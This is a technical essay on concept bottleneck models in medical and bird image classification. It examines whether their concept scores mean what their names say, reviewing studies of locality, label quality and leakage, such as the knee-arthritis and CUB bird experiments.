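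In the knee example, the harm depends on the training scheme. If f was trained independently, it learned from the true concept labels, so its weight of 3 reflects how strongly real spurs predict severe arthritis, and a zero means "no spur". With sequential or joint training, f learned from g's scores, so its weight reflects how much more common severe arthritis is at the hospital with the marker, and a low score means something like "this x-ray comes from elsewhere". The radiologist who enters a zero would then unknowingly give f false information about her patient.

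### Transparent computation and transparent meanings

The word "interpretable" tends to combine two properties that the example separates. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) calls them functional and semantic transparency. A model is functionally transparent if people understand the function that connects its variables, including what would happen if they changed its parameters. It is semantically transparent if they understand what the variables stand for. The label predictor in the example is completely functionally transparent, but its spur score is not semantically transparent. Madsen and colleagues make a similar distinction between the causal and semantic faithfulness of explanations.

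Barbiero (2025), in a lecture also titled *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, illustrates the difference with a car that decides whether to brake. Its rule has two yes-or-no inputs, "green light" and "ambulance", and the car brakes if the light is not green or if there is an ambulance. Trying all four combinations of inputs reveals the entire rule, but not whether the car is safe. If the "green light" input responded to red lights instead, the same rule would make the car stop at green and drive through red.

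Good predictions do not show what the concepts mean either. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) describes a model that decides whether a digit is even but has swapped its concepts, so that its "one" score is high for zeros and its "zero" score is high for ones. If f has learned to answer "even" whenever the "one" score is high, every answer is correct. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. A readable f would help here, because anyone who knows arithmetic would suspect a rule that treats one as even, but it would not help with the hospital marker, because a radiologist would expect a positive weight on bone spurs.

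Developers usually give concepts their intended meaning by training g on concept labels. Labels rule out a simple swap, since a "zero" score that responded to ones would be wrong on nearly every training image. But they cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the training data, as the spur and the marker might. To separate those features, developers need images that contain only one of them.

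### Only one interpretable layer

Some supporters of interpretable models also argue that much of a bottleneck model stays opaque. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that methods for giving a network's units recognizable meanings worked on at most one layer, leaving the meanings of units in other layers unknown. They want people to be able to understand and modify the information flowing through the whole network, but they doubt that anyone could specify the necessary concepts by hand. There could be thousands of concepts, and each would have to go in the right layer, because early layers detect colors and textures and later layers combine these into objects.

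Their example also concerns arthritis, where doctors might want to include both the shape of the joint, a relatively simple concept, and bone spurs, a more complex one. Ideally, an early layer would represent the shape and a deeper layer the spurs. The methods they reviewed put all the concepts in the same layer, so doctors could not see how the model used the joint's shape to recognize a spur.

As Rudin and colleagues warn, the step from concepts to outcome, f, can also be opaque. In the knee model of Koh and colleagues, f is a small network. A linear f is easier to read, but the one in the bird model has 22,400 weights, one for each pair of a concept and a species. In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, Barbiero and colleagues cite the classic estimate that people can handle about seven variables at a time.

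A linear f may also be too simple for the task. Koh and colleagues replaced the small network in their knee model with a linear layer and found that correcting the concepts improved the grades less than it had with the network, although both versions were similarly accurate without corrections. They could not explain why. Rudin and colleagues suggest intermediate designs, such as neural additive models, which learn a separate curve for each concept and add the results. A user can examine each curve, and the model can still learn, for example, that severe narrowing matters far more than twice as much as moderate narrowing.

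Under Rudin and colleagues' distinction, a concept bottleneck model is therefore at best partially interpretable. Grote views such compromises more favorably. He distinguishes a strong form of interpretability by design, which uses simple models throughout, from a moderate form, which combines deep learning with interpretable components. He thinks the strong form may not be feasible in medicine but that the moderate form serves clinical purposes considerably better. A concept bottleneck model would be an example of the moderate form.

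### Understanding one level without the level below

In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the black box was indeed relocated to the concept predictor. Their end-to-end knee model had the same architecture as their bottleneck model, including an 18-layer image network, and differed only in not being trained on concepts. Training on concepts does not make those 18 layers easier to follow.

The best reply is that people can understand a system at one level without understanding the levels below it. In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, Barbiero and colleagues imagine Donald Duck using a thermostat with an eight-position wheel, a numeric display and no manual. He turns the wheel to 6, and later he is sweating and the display reads 1. Without knowing any electronics, he infers that turning the wheel up makes the room hotter and the number smaller, and he correctly predicts that position 4 will be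 comfortable.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* gives this idea a formal version. An outcome Y is conditionally interpretable given a set of concepts C if

I(Y; Xⱼ | C) = 0

for every input feature Xⱼ outside the set. The left side is the mutual information between the outcome and the feature once the concepts are known, in other words how much the feature would still tell us about the outcome. A bottleneck guarantees that this is zero for the model's own output, because f receives nothing except the concept scores. Someone who knows the scores can predict the output without looking at a single pixel.

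A concept bottleneck makes the model much easier to check. Suppose a person wants to confirm that she can predict a model's output for every possible input. There are about 10^30 possible 10-by-10 images made of black or white pixels, but only 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no concepts, which she could go through in a spreadsheet.

The reply shows that an opaque g does not make f opaque, but it assumes that the user knows what f's inputs mean. Donald can connect the wheel to the temperature because he can feel how warm the room is. If he could see only the wheel and the display, he could learn how one affects the other but not that either has anything to do with heat. The radiologist is in Donald's position only if she can compare the spur score with the knee.

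### A lab test, a colleague and a nearly finished diagnosis

Doctors routinely rely on measurements they could not explain. A doctor may enter a creatinine value into a formula for kidney function without knowing the chemistry behind the measurement, and the formula is no harder to understand as a result. Durán and Jongsma give the related example of software that displays a blood analysis, whose users do not need to know how it stores the hemoglobin value. The relocation objection is therefore weak if its only point is that the user cannot follow how an input was produced.

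A critic could answer that some chemist understands the laboratory test, whereas nobody understands g. This difference matters because the chemist can predict which substances would interfere with the test. However, Grote points out that the workings of drugs and the causes of diseases are also often poorly understood, and asks why opaque models should be worse. Part of his answer is that results from a drug trial carry over to new settings more reliably than a network's accuracy does. A network can fail when a hospital uses different cameras or has different patients. This is a reason to demand more evidence about g than about a blood test, particularly evidence from the hospital that will use g.

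Suppose a radiologist phones a surgeon and says that an x-ray shows a bone spur. The surgeon cannot follow what happened in the radiologist's visual system. If she asks how he recognized the spur, his answer will be a post hoc explanation, and Hatherley and colleagues note that such explanations often do not match how people reached their judgments. Relocation and regress therefore apply to the radiologist as much as to g. Yet few people would say that the surgeon's reasoning becomes a black box because it starts from his report.

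The surgeon has good reason to believe that her colleague means what she does by "bone spur", because he learned the term from similar cases and would agree that a marker in the corner is irrelevant. She has less reason to assume this of a network. Grote cites research in which image networks relied more on texture than on shape, unlike people. In a medical image, that could mean relying on lighting instead of the structure of a tumor. The colleague can also point to the spur, while a standard concept predictor only returns a number. The surgeon should therefore worry less about g's opacity than about whether its "bone spur" output tracks what she means by the term.

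The third case favors the critics. A bottleneck could have a single concept, "signs of severe arthritis", and a label predictor that copies its score. This model satisfies the definition of a concept bottleneck model, and f is as simple as possible. But a radiologist who asks why the model predicted severe arthritis would learn only that it detected signs of severe arthritis. Relocation is a decisive objection here, because everything that needed explaining happens inside g.

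How much relocation matters thus depends on how the work is divided between g and f. The knee model falls in the middle. Since radiologists grade knees by the same concepts, f mostly has to learn a practice that its users already know. g has to judge how narrow the joint space is, or whether a bump on the bone is a spur. If a radiologist disagrees with the model's grade, the cause is probably one of these judgments rather than how f combines them.

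Developers could split the concepts into finer ones, such as the outline of the bone, but the network that predicts the finest concepts would always remain unexplained. They could sensibly stop at concepts that users can judge for themselves. A radiologist can judge whether an x-ray shows bone spurs, but most patients could not find one, so the same model might explain very little to a patient without a doctor's help.

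### Whether explaining g leads to a regress

Durán and Jongsma's regress begins with an opaque algorithm A and a second algorithm P that is supposed to make A transparent, for example by drawing a heat map. The user sees an appealing picture and comes to believe that it shows how A works. To be justified in believing this, she would need to know that P is transparent too, and P might itself ignore important variables. Durán and Jongsma conclude that transparency only moves the problem of opacity from A to P. They propose trusting medical algorithms based on evidence that they are reliable, without requiring anyone to understand how the algorithms work.

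The regress argument assumes that transparency comes from a separate algorithm, but a readable label predictor needs no second algorithm to explain it. The regress can start only if someone tries to explain the concept predictor g with a heat map. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero et al.) supports this point. A user who relies on a simpler model to understand the original has to verify both that the simpler model matches the original and that it matches her own concepts.

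The regress is also awkward for critics of bottlenecks, because some of their evidence comes from the same post hoc tools. Huang and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a standard bottleneck model and found that the map for "gray forehead" concentrated on the bird's underside. If saliency maps are too unreliable to explain a diagnosis, this one cannot show on its own that the concept has the wrong meaning.

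Huang and colleagues also removed the bird's head from the image, and the predicted probability of a gray forehead fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. This test compares g's output before and after a change to its input. It has its own problems, since a headless bird is unlike anything in the training data, but it doesn't depend on a second algorithm that also needs explaining.

The regress is therefore a problem for anyone who claims that people can follow the whole model, or who wants to know why g misread a particular knee. The more modest aim of finding out whether the spur score tracks spurs is still achievable, because experiments and comparisons with what radiologists see can provide evidence about that. The claim about meaning cannot be dismissed in the same way. Any trained network might produce a score that doesn't track its concept. Whether a particular score tracks its concept is an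 empirical question, and the answer could differ between models and even between concepts in the same model.

### What a readable label predictor still provides

Suppose all three claims are true of a model: its concept predictor g is opaque, at least one concept score does not mean what its name suggests, and the only available explanations of g are unreliable. A simple f would still have several uses.

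The bottleneck limits the risks the model can output. In the example, both concept scores lie between 0 and 1, so the final score lies between −3 and 2 and the risk between about 5% and 88%. These limits hold for every x-ray from any hospital, whatever g responds to. Establishing such limits for an end-to-end network would generally require analyzing the whole network.

The formula also lets experts object to the model's policy. If the spur score is 0, the predicted risk cannot exceed 27%, even with the highest possible narrowing score. A radiologist who thinks extreme narrowing alone can indicate severe arthritis can reject this rule before the model is used on any patient. She does not need to know how g works, because her objection would apply even if g were perfect.

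Concept scores also help developers trace errors. Knab and colleagues point out that developers can check whether a model detected the concepts badly or combined correct concepts badly, and then repair only the faulty part. If the model reports a spur score of 0.9 for a knee without a spur, the fault is in g. If both concept scores are right and the predicted risk is still far off, the fault is in f, or the model lacks a concept it needs. Developers would have no such starting point with an end-to-end network that predicted 52% for the same knee.

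These checks can make people trust a model less. Rudin and colleagues count this as a success because they think an interpretable model should let users decide whether to trust it, and users may decide not to. A radiologist who has found three false spurs in a morning has a specific reason to ignore the model's spur score.

She could even enter every concept herself. The concept predictor would then have no influence on the result, and f would work like a paper scoring sheet. If f was trained independently, her entries would also mean the same thing as the labels it learned from. She would lose the automatic readings but still have a rule for combining her own, and she could follow every step of it.

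## What concept predictors respond to

*Concept alignment* is the match between what a score responds to and what its name means to people. Most tests examine one part of alignment, *locality*, which means that the network predicts a concept only from the part of the input that shows it. For example, a bone spur score should depend on the edges of the bones, not on a marker in the corner of the x-ray.

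*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as a minimal set of input features that is enough to predict the concept fully. For "red beak", these are the pixels of the beak. If a concept depends on the whole image, no pixels lie outside the region, so requiring a predictor to ignore such pixels has no effect.

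Locality differs from leakage, which concerns what information a score carries rather than where it comes from. A network could respect locality by finding a spur in the right place and still leak by encoding how severe the arthritis looks in the exact value of its score. Raman and colleagues also found that an existing measure of extra information in concept scores stayed low, between 0.05 and 0.10, for networks that differed widely in how well they respected locality.

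A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between a concept and something that isn't part of it, such as the hospital marker. Researchers usually worry that a model relying on the link will fail where the link doesn't hold. A violation of locality spoils the explanation even if the link holds everywhere and every prediction is right. Such violations can also occur without a spurious correlation, as Raman and colleagues found with artificial images.

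### Saliency maps of birds

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps for the concept scores of bird models. One of their three methods, Integrated Gradients, gradually turns a baseline image (here, random noise) into the photograph and adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, whether the researchers had trained the model jointly or independently. For "leg color", none of the three methods highlighted the leg. Further maps showed the same problem on training images where both models had predicted the concept correctly.

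These saliency maps show only a few birds, and the reliability of saliency methods is disputed. A map that highlights the whole bird could mean that the score depends on the whole bird, or that the method highlights too much. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

Huang and colleagues drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around the peak of each concept's map and counted a success if the box contained the relevant body part. Standard bottleneck models built on eight different networks had success rates between 11.7% and 26.2%. The model that identified species most accurately, at 81.5%, had the lowest success rate.

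This evidence is much broader than a few pictures, but it still depends on a saliency method, a variant of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, and the three lowest rates came from transformers, so the method may have caused some of the failures.

### Changing the image instead

Raman and colleagues avoided saliency maps by changing the image and recording how much the concept score changed. They used three measures, each averaged over the concepts:

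- *Adversarial change*: keep the concept's region fixed and search for the change to the rest of the image that moves the score the most.
- *In-distribution change*: among real images with the same label for the concept, find the one whose score differs most from the original image's score.
- *Masking*: black out the concept's own region and record the change in its score, then do the same with the regions of other concepts that don't overlap with it. A network that respects locality should react strongly when its own region disappears and hardly at all otherwise.

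On each measure, 0 means the score did not change and 1 means it moved all the way from absent to present or back. Raman and colleagues call adversarial change "locality leakage" and in-distribution change "locality intervention", but neither is leakage or an intervention in the usual sense.

Their artificial images had one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. Every position had two concepts, "is triangle" and "is square". The shapes were independent, so a network could not infer the shape in one position from the shape in another. The researchers also used the CUB birds and COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. For COCO, the concepts were ten kinds of objects.

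On the artificial images, every network identified all the shapes correctly, yet the adversarial change was at least 0.4, and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers. For these convolutional networks, depth mattered more than any other design choice, even when the researchers held constant the number of parameters or the area of the image that each unit could use. This pattern did not hold for fully connected networks.

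Changes to training helped little. Networks trained for 30 or more passes through the data had perfect concept accuracy and an adversarial change of at least 0.9. Penalizing large weights reduced the adversarial change to 0.5, but only by making the network less accurate. Training on adversarial images left it between 0.6 and 0.9.

This test is harsh because specially designed changes can fool most image networks. A high value shows that pixels elsewhere can influence the score, not that they usually do. Masking is closer to what a user might care about. Raman and colleagues applied masking to standard models and to two newer designs: concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector as well as a score, and probabilistic concept bottleneck models, which also represent uncertainty about that vector.

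| Images and model | Adversarial change | Own region masked | Other regions masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, standard | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes, concept embedding | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes, probabilistic | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Birds, standard | not measured | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, concept embedding | not measured | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds, probabilistic | not measured | 0.008 | 0.007 |
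| Scenes, standard | not measured | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Scenes, concept embedding | not measured | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Scenes, probabilistic | not measured | 0.024 | 0.008 |

With shapes, the standard model responded almost exactly as it should when regions were blacked out, although it had the worst possible adversarial result. When a triangle is blacked out, its "triangle" score should fall from 1 to 0 and its "square" score should stay at 0, for an average change of 0.5. In the two newer designs, blacking out an unrelated shape changed the scores almost as much as blacking out the right one. Raman and colleagues recommend these designs, partly because their adversarial change was lower, but the masking results for shapes favor the standard model.

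The bird results are worse for every design. The small numbers are partly to be expected, because most of the 112 attributes are absent from any given bird, and covering a tail cannot remove a color that isn't there. But covering the right part had hardly more effect than covering a wrong one, which is harder to explain. Covering the belly changed the scores for the back and forehead as much as the scores for the belly. When Raman and colleagues looked only at confident predictions about the tail, even large masks did not change them much. They think the networks infer the tail's color from the rest of the bird.

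The in-distribution measure fell when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for birds and scenes. This measure is weaker evidence about locality than the other two, because it compares different images without keeping the concept's region fixed. A network that misread one beak would also get a high value.

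Raman and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why variety should matter. Suppose a network already knows some concepts perfectly, and *s* facts about them, such as "the wing is black", each predict whether the tail is black. Each prediction is wrong in at most a share α of the images where the fact holds, and each fact holds in at least a share β of all images. A predictor that never uses the tail can then keep its error to at most

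α + (1 − β)^s.

If α is 0.02, β is 0.3 and there are ten such facts, the limit is about 4.8%, so the network would predict tail attributes with more than 95% accuracy while ignoring the tail. The proof assumes that the facts are independent, but the attributes of birds are not, so the formula is better read as an illustration than a guarantee.

Later tests on birds agree with the masking results. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to, a concept embedding model's score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on average. Blurring a random area had half that effect. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a user watching the scores would have seen almost no reason for the change. This is possible because these models also use the concepts' vectors to predict the species.

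Saralajew and colleagues also cite a deletion test from *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025). The test used label-free models, which rely on a language model to propose concepts instead of on human labels. The models' concept scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after the region showing the concept was deleted.

### How much depends on the labels

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) reply in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* that the problem may lie in the training data rather than the bottleneck. Wrong labels can mislead a network, and so can features that always occur together, like the spur and the hospital marker.

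They tested this with artificial pictures of three playing cards on a random background. The concepts were the cards, and the outcome was the type of hand in three-card poker. Every label was correct and every labeled card was visible. In two versions of the dataset, the cards varied from image to image and could be any of the 52. In a third version, which used only 11 cards, each type of hand always consisted of the same three cards, much as every bird of a species has the same attributes in the processed CUB data.

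Furby and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to see which cards the network relied on. This saliency method passes a score backward through the network and divides it among the pixels. If the network ignored a card's location, about a third of the positive relevance would fall on that card. With varied cards, 70% to 80% fell on the correct card for most concepts, compared with 30% to 40% for a network with the same architecture but no concept training.

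Concept accuracy was even higher with fixed hands (99.99% versus about 99.9%), but the network predicted most concepts largely from the wrong cards. The four of clubs was one exception. It appeared with two other fours in one hand, and with the three of hearts and the five of diamonds in another. Only its own pixels were present in both hands, so the network learned to use them. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the network could predict both perfectly by finding either one.

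This experiment also relies on saliency maps, but unreliable maps would not easily explain why the same architecture did so much better with varied cards. The experiment shows that a standard bottleneck can learn aligned concepts without any change to its design, and that accurate labels are not enough if the concepts don't vary separately. It is less clear how far the good result extends, since playing cards are much easier to tell apart than signs of disease.

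Saralajew and colleagues found that labels had a similar effect on networks trained with images of real birds. They trained one kind of network twice, once on the species-wide labels that most researchers use and once on the crowdworkers' original labels for each image. This network computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so the researchers didn't need a saliency map to see which patch produced a score. They counted a success if the distance from the patch to the right body part was within 15% of the diagonal of the box around the bird.

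With species-wide labels, the network succeeded for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. It predicted the colors of bellies, wings and tails from the head, which is very informative about the species. With labels for each image, the rates were 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, but only 8% for tails and 4% for legs. Better labels therefore reduced the problem but did not solve it. Restricting the network to small patches did not solve it either, because it could choose the wrong patch.

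Blurring body parts confirmed that concept predictors trained on species-wide labels rely on heads. When the researchers blurred the head, the scores for head concepts fell by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1. When they blurred another part, the scores for that part's concepts fell by only 0.135.

High concept accuracy on the bird labels is also suspicious. The species-wide labels match the labels for individual images only about 82% of the time, or 84% counting only labels the crowdworkers were certain about. A network that reported just what each image showed would therefore agree with the species-wide labels about 82% of the time, but the standard bottleneck model agreed 94.8% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracy far above 82% requires guessing attributes from the species.

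The 82% threshold is probably somewhat too low. Some of the disagreement comes from crowdworkers' mistakes, which a majority vote within the species corrects, so a network that read every image properly could score higher. But some comes from hidden body parts and differences between males and females, and in those cases a network can match the species-wide labels only by ignoring what the image shows. High concept accuracy therefore doesn't establish alignment, and on this dataset it can even indicate poor alignment.

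### Medical images

Furby and colleagues repeated their experiment with CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest x-rays. Software had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, so some labels were wrong. The concepts were 13 observations, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and the outcome was whether the x-ray showed no findings. Concept accuracy averaged about 75%.

The saliency maps only partly matched outlines drawn by radiologists. The maps highlighted different areas for different concepts, and in the published examples most of these areas were in roughly the right place. However, for every concept, less than 40% of the positive relevance on average fell inside the outline. This figure is not comparable with the 70% to 80% for playing cards, because an outlined finding may fill much less of the image than a card does.

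Furby and colleagues then trained models on x-rays that all had the same combination of three, four or five findings. The maps now looked much the same for every finding. For lung opacity, these models put more relevance inside the outline than the models trained on varied x-rays. Furby and colleagues suggest that a network that uses one area of the lung for every finding will get the location right for whichever finding belongs there. A good result for one concept can therefore be a coincidence, so it helps to check several concepts together.

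In a more recent test on breast ultrasound, Tonmoy, Che and colleagues (*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, 2026) built models that compute each concept score from a coarse map of the image, so the map is part of the calculation rather than an explanation added later. In a standard bottleneck model, only 14.9% of the activation for concepts describing the lesion, such as its shape and margin, was inside the lesion. Penalizing activation in the wrong place during training raised this to 81.5%.

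The area under the ROC curve for the concepts rose much less, from 0.741 to 0.771. Comparing only these accuracy figures would have given little idea of how differently the two models used the image. The maps are not conclusive, though, because distant pixels can influence each cell in a deep network's map. Blurring the lesion and checking how the scores change would be a more direct test. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), another study of medical images, likewise criticizes existing bottlenecks for making it hard to verify that a concept is based on the right visual evidence.

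Alignment can also fail in ways that have nothing to do with location. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, studied ultrasound videos of the heart. Their model predicted two concepts, the volume of the left ventricle when full and after it contracts, and used them to calculate the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood pumped out with each beat:

ejection fraction = 100 × (full volume − contracted volume) / full volume.

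The model was first trained using only the correct ejection fractions. Its average error was 6.9 percentage points, about the same as the 7.1 of a model without a bottleneck. But it estimated every full volume at between 1.6 and 2.0 milliliters, when the true average was 91.6. The error in ejection fraction could still be low because the formula gives the same result if both volumes shrink by the same factor. For example, volumes of 100 and 40 milliliters give an ejection fraction of 60%, and so do volumes of 2 and 0.8.

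A doctor who used these volumes to check for an enlarged heart would be badly misled, and no test of where the model looks would reveal the problem. Adding the true volumes to the training data cut the average error in the full volume from 89.8 to 25.8 milliliters, while the error in the ejection fraction rose by 0.4 points. The first version had no concept labels, unlike a standard concept bottleneck model, but Han and Kim warn that researchers could miss the same failure if they measure concept error only relative to some average instead of in milliliters.

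Much less is known about the knee model. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found that 72 used the CUB bird dataset, while only six used the OAI knee dataset. The evidence on alignment therefore comes largely from a dataset whose usual labels make the problem more likely.

The knee labels are better in that they describe individual images. But many healthy knees share the zeros filled in for missing readings, so a network might predict many of the concepts fairly well by judging how severe the arthritis looks overall. The most informative test cases would be knees with large spurs and a normal joint space, or a narrow joint space and no spurs, because a network that judged only overall severity would get at least one of the two signs wrong.

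## Leakage: concept scores that carry more than the concept

Even a network that looks for bone spurs in the right place can produce scores that leak, meaning they contain information beyond the named concepts. The label predictor, f, was supposed to be the transparent part of the model. When scores leak, people can still read the weights of f, but the weights no longer show how much the named concepts matter.

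Suppose three knees each have a bone spur, and their arthritis is grade 2, grade 3 and grade 4. The concept predictor, g, gives them spur scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. All three scores round to "present", so concept accuracy is perfect. If f received only the word "present", it would have to give every knee the same grade. But if it receives the scores, it can use the formula

grade = 5.7 × spur − 1.4,

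which gives about 2.0, 3.2 and 4.0. After rounding, all three grades are right.

A radiologist who read the formula literally would conclude that a spur adds 5.7 grades, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 4. She might also look at the first knee, agree that it has a spur, and enter a 1 to confirm it. Although she only confirmed the model's finding, the predicted grade would jump from 2 to 4 because her 1 replaced the 0.6, which also contained information about severity.

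Not every difference between soft scores is leakage. A score of 0.6 could mean that the spur is hard to see, and f would then be right to treat it with caution. Researchers usually say that a score ĉ leaks information about the outcome y if it reveals more about y than the true concept c does:

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y),

where I is mutual information. A score that depended only on the spur and some random error could not satisfy this inequality.

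### How training leads to leakage

Joint training directly rewards leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that has to distinguish cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts can't distinguish them. But g can learn to score fur slightly higher than tail for cats, and tail slightly higher than fur for dogs, which increases the concept error a little and reduces the outcome error a lot. The lower the weight λ on concept errors, the more this reduces the total training loss.

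Sequential training removes this incentive because g never receives the outcome, but f can still exploit any useful pattern in g's scores. Independent training gives f only the true concept labels, so f cannot learn what a score of 0.6 tends to mean. Hard concepts are binary, so f never receives the 0.6.

### One concept at a time

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage by training knee models with only one of the ten concepts. They compared these models with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. A model that relied on the concept alone should not do much better than this predictor. The table gives the root mean square error in the predicted grade, which runs from 0 to 3 in this dataset.

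| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

With only one concept, the joint models did far better than that concept should have allowed. Their error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the predictor given the concept's true value. Adding the other nine concepts barely helped the joint models, presumably because the one score already contained most of what the network could detect about severity. The sequential and independent models had errors close to those of the predictor given the true values.

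Label noise might explain small gaps, because the "true" values are human readings and a network trained on thousands of them might average out some of the readers' errors. But noise could hardly explain a gap as large as the one between 0.44 and 0.80.

The test exaggerates the incentive to leak, since nobody would deploy a knee model with one concept. But Margeloiu and colleagues also found signs of leakage in bird models with all 112 concepts. They measured how much each concept contributed to the predictions and compared this with a predictor trained on true concepts. The agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for sequential training and 0.24 for joint training. A user who wanted to know which features distinguish a species would therefore get quite different answers from these models than from the predictor trained on true concepts.

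### Early attempts to stop it

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that several natural remedies, including sequential training, are not enough to prevent leakage. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained g to predict the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They then trained f to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. Since neither concept was ever present, f should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

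This worked because a soft score reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "four" and "not four". Some digits look more like a four than others, so the score preserves information about the digit's shape, which f can use to guess whether the digit is odd or even. The same could happen with knees if severe arthritis tends to come with larger, more obvious spurs. The spur score would then rise with severity even though nobody trained g to predict severity.

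Another remedy is to add unlabeled units, in the hope that they will capture whatever the named concepts leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three independent concepts, where the outcome was whether at least two were present. A joint model with only two of the concepts reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.999, while a network given the true values of those two reached 0.875, because the joint model's two scores also contained information about the missing concept. Adding an unlabeled unit did not fix this, because the unit did not consistently learn the missing concept and sometimes contained information about the other two.

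They also tried concept whitening, a method Rudin helped develop that makes the concept representations uncorrelated. They could still predict each concept from the representations of the others, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Hard concepts are a more direct solution, although Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even these can carry unintended information if there are enough of them. Havasi and colleagues tried to make hard concepts more practical by predicting them one after another, so that g could learn, for example, that an animal with fur doesn't have scales. They also added a *side channel*, a set of unnamed yes-or-no units for information that the concepts lack. Users can switch it off if they need a prediction that depends only on named concepts.

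In the bird experiments of Havasi and colleagues, predicting the concepts in sequence raised the share of birds with all 112 concepts right from 68.0% to 81.4%. A soft joint model with λ = 0.01 got all the concepts right for only 0.1% of birds but identified the correct species for 82.1%. This contrast is limited evidence of leakage, because a single wrong concept counts as a failure and the other 111 might still identify the species. Better evidence is that when the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the true ones, the soft joint models quickly got worse at identifying species, while the hard models improved.

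The hard models had an advantage, however, because their label predictor f had a hidden layer of 200 units, while the soft models used a linear one. The hidden layer made f harder to interpret, although hard concepts made its inputs easier to interpret.

### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy cannot detect leakage, as the three knees illustrate. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore developed two scores based on mutual information. For each concept, their concepts-task leakage score is

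CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. CTL is zero if the predicted concept reveals no more about the outcome than the true concept does. Their interconcept leakage score, ICL, similarly measures whether two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true concepts do.

Two models trained on images of colored 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01, both had essentially perfect concept accuracy and task accuracy. But when given the true concepts, the λ = 0.1 model lost no accuracy, while the λ = 0.01 model did 67.4 percentage points worse than a label predictor trained on true concepts. The λ = 0.01 model was also leakier by both CTL and ICL.

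Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest for photographs of skin lesions, the only medical data among them. CTL is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't replace testing what happens when people correct the concepts.

Parisini and colleagues also used the scores to investigate what causes leakage. Leakage was higher when λ was low and when models passed on logits instead of probabilities. Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Raising λ reduced leakage up to a point, but leakage in soft models never fell to zero, and very high values of λ sometimes increased it again.

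They found that leakage increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when the outcome depended on the concepts in a way that a linear label predictor f could not represent. The concept scores became distorted to make up for what f could not compute. Choosing a linear f for readability can therefore push part of the reasoning back into g, where nobody can follow it. This might explain why correcting concepts helped less when Koh and colleagues used a linear label predictor in their knee model, a result they could not account for.

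Low leakage scores can also be misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues measured CTL for four designs:

| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage by this measure because it predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts. That also means its concept scores don't explain the prediction. These figures come from one training run per design.

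*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a different check, in which the researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images and then retrained the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the image or the outcome, so a model that can still predict the outcome must be getting the information from somewhere other than the named concepts. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in this test or in a second one that revealed all the true concepts, but a label-free model leaked strongly.

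### Removing leakage during training

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the usual training objective. The objective requires the spur score to contain enough information to predict spurs, but it doesn't require the score to exclude other information. In principle, a score could encode the entire x-ray and still satisfy the objective.

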